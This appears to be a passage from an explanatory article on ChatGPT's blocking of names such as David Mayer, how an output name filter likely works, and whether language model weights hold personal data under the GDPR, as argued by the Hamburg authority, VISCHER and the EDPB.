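Around the start of December 2024, people who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it begin an answer, delete the text and display an error message. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Within days, The Independent found that the name worked again but that several others still caused the error.

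404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* identified two of the others as the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, was also on the list. He wrote on Twitter that he had filed a request under the right to be forgotten, which suggests that OpenAI used the block to handle such requests. But ZME Science, which reported his post, considered this explanation far from confirmed. ChatGPT's answers to questions about the problem gave privacy concerns or incomplete datasets as possible causes, but these answers are very weak evidence because a language model has no direct access to a separate program that checks its output.

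Another report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The first name on the list was probably that of Brian Hood, in 2023. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but a simple filter of this kind could work in three steps:

1. The model chooses the next token, and the system adds it to the answer.
2. A separate program checks whether the answer so far contains a name on its list. It has to compare letters, since a name may span several tokens.
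3. If it finds a match, it stops the model and replaces the answer with an error message.

This would explain why users saw an answer begin and then disappear. 404 Media found that the chat also ended if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt, so the system apparently checked prompts as well as answers.

The filter only compares text, so it can't tell which David Mayer an answer is about, although Sakata and colleagues found that language models can often use context to tell apart people who share a name. Suppose 1,000 answers a day would contain the name, and 20 of them are about the man who asked for removal. The filter blocks all 1,000, so 98% of the blocked answers are about other people or mention the name in passing. If ten more answers describe him only by his job, the filter doesn't block any of them.

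Like refusal training, a name filter can draw attention to the people it is meant to protect, because anyone can test names and find out who is blocked.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, objects that companies can't just hide false information from users while processing it internally. Her objection depends on whether a model's weights contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights don't contain personal data, a company can comply by correcting the model's output, for which a filter or a web search might be enough.

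Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in July 2024 that people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the model. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the example of a sentence about a woman called Mia Müller. A typical tokenizer splits her name into M, ia, Mü and ller, none of which means anything on its own. The weights record that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a pattern in German and not information about her. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something the person owns. The paper also cites Denmark's regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report.

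The Hamburg authority describes tokens correctly but leaves out what the model does with them. The layers that process a well-known name also add attributes of the person, so the weights must hold more than spelling patterns. The authority also argues that an output can match the training data by coincidence, but coincidence can't explain how models trained on invented people can correctly answer questions about those people's randomly chosen details.

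Hamburg's authority also argues that attacks that extract training data are too laborious to count as a way of identifying someone, since the court counts only lawful ways that don't take disproportionate time, money or labour. This is reasonable for an obscure person's phone number, but much less convincing for a celebrity's birthplace, which anyone can get by asking the model.

HmbBfDI also maintains that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking damage to the whole model. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the chatbot brought up the bridge in every answer. But Anthropic deliberately set that feature unnaturally high and wasn't trying to correct a fact. A single weight edit can have side effects, but it usually does far less damage than that.

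The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position. In its view, a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they appeared often in training, and the right prompt gives access to them. Whether someone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's view, though "few" is probably out of date now that the largest models store even obscure facts from Wikipedia.

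In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance for regulators across Europe, rejected the idea that models never contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. A model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training can't count as anonymous. For other models, a developer who claims anonymity has to show that two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

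- someone extracting that person's data from the model itself,
- someone obtaining the data from the model's answers, whether deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. A public model may therefore fail the test while a similar one available only to a company's employees passes it.

The European Data Protection Board left regulators to assess each model separately and didn't require companies to edit weights. Its list of possible safeguards includes output filters, techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training, and unlearning when people report that a model has memorised their data. Companies can choose among these measures, so a regulator that finds personal data in a model's weights might still accept a filter in some cases.

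The opinion also recognises that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model because the model infers statistically. That could help Schrems and Holmen, though Jansen questions whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data. By the article's test, the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case under this test because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact. How to handle personal data in models was still an open question in 2025, when Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, sought comments through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

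### What OpenAI has disclosed

In its reported statements about Schrems, Holmen and Mayer, OpenAI mentioned blocking, web search and privacy tools, but not changing a model's weights for one person. It could still make such changes without disclosing them, and the three cases provide no evidence about other providers. People can send correction and deletion requests through OpenAI's Privacy Center, and Davies reports that the company also has safety systems meant to make defamatory answers less likely.

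OpenAI also tries to keep some personal information out of its models with a tool called Privacy Filter, which masks details such as names and phone numbers in training data (OpenAI, 2025). The company designed it to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. The tool can't change a model that has already been trained. It also wouldn't necessarily have helped Holmen, because a model trained on no information about someone can still generate a false story about them.

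Companies have practical reasons to prefer filters and searches to weight edits. OpenAI stopped filtering David Mayer's name within days, whereas reversing one of many edits to the same weights could disturb the others. A filter or search can also keep working when the company replaces the model, but an edit would have to be made and tested again for each new model.
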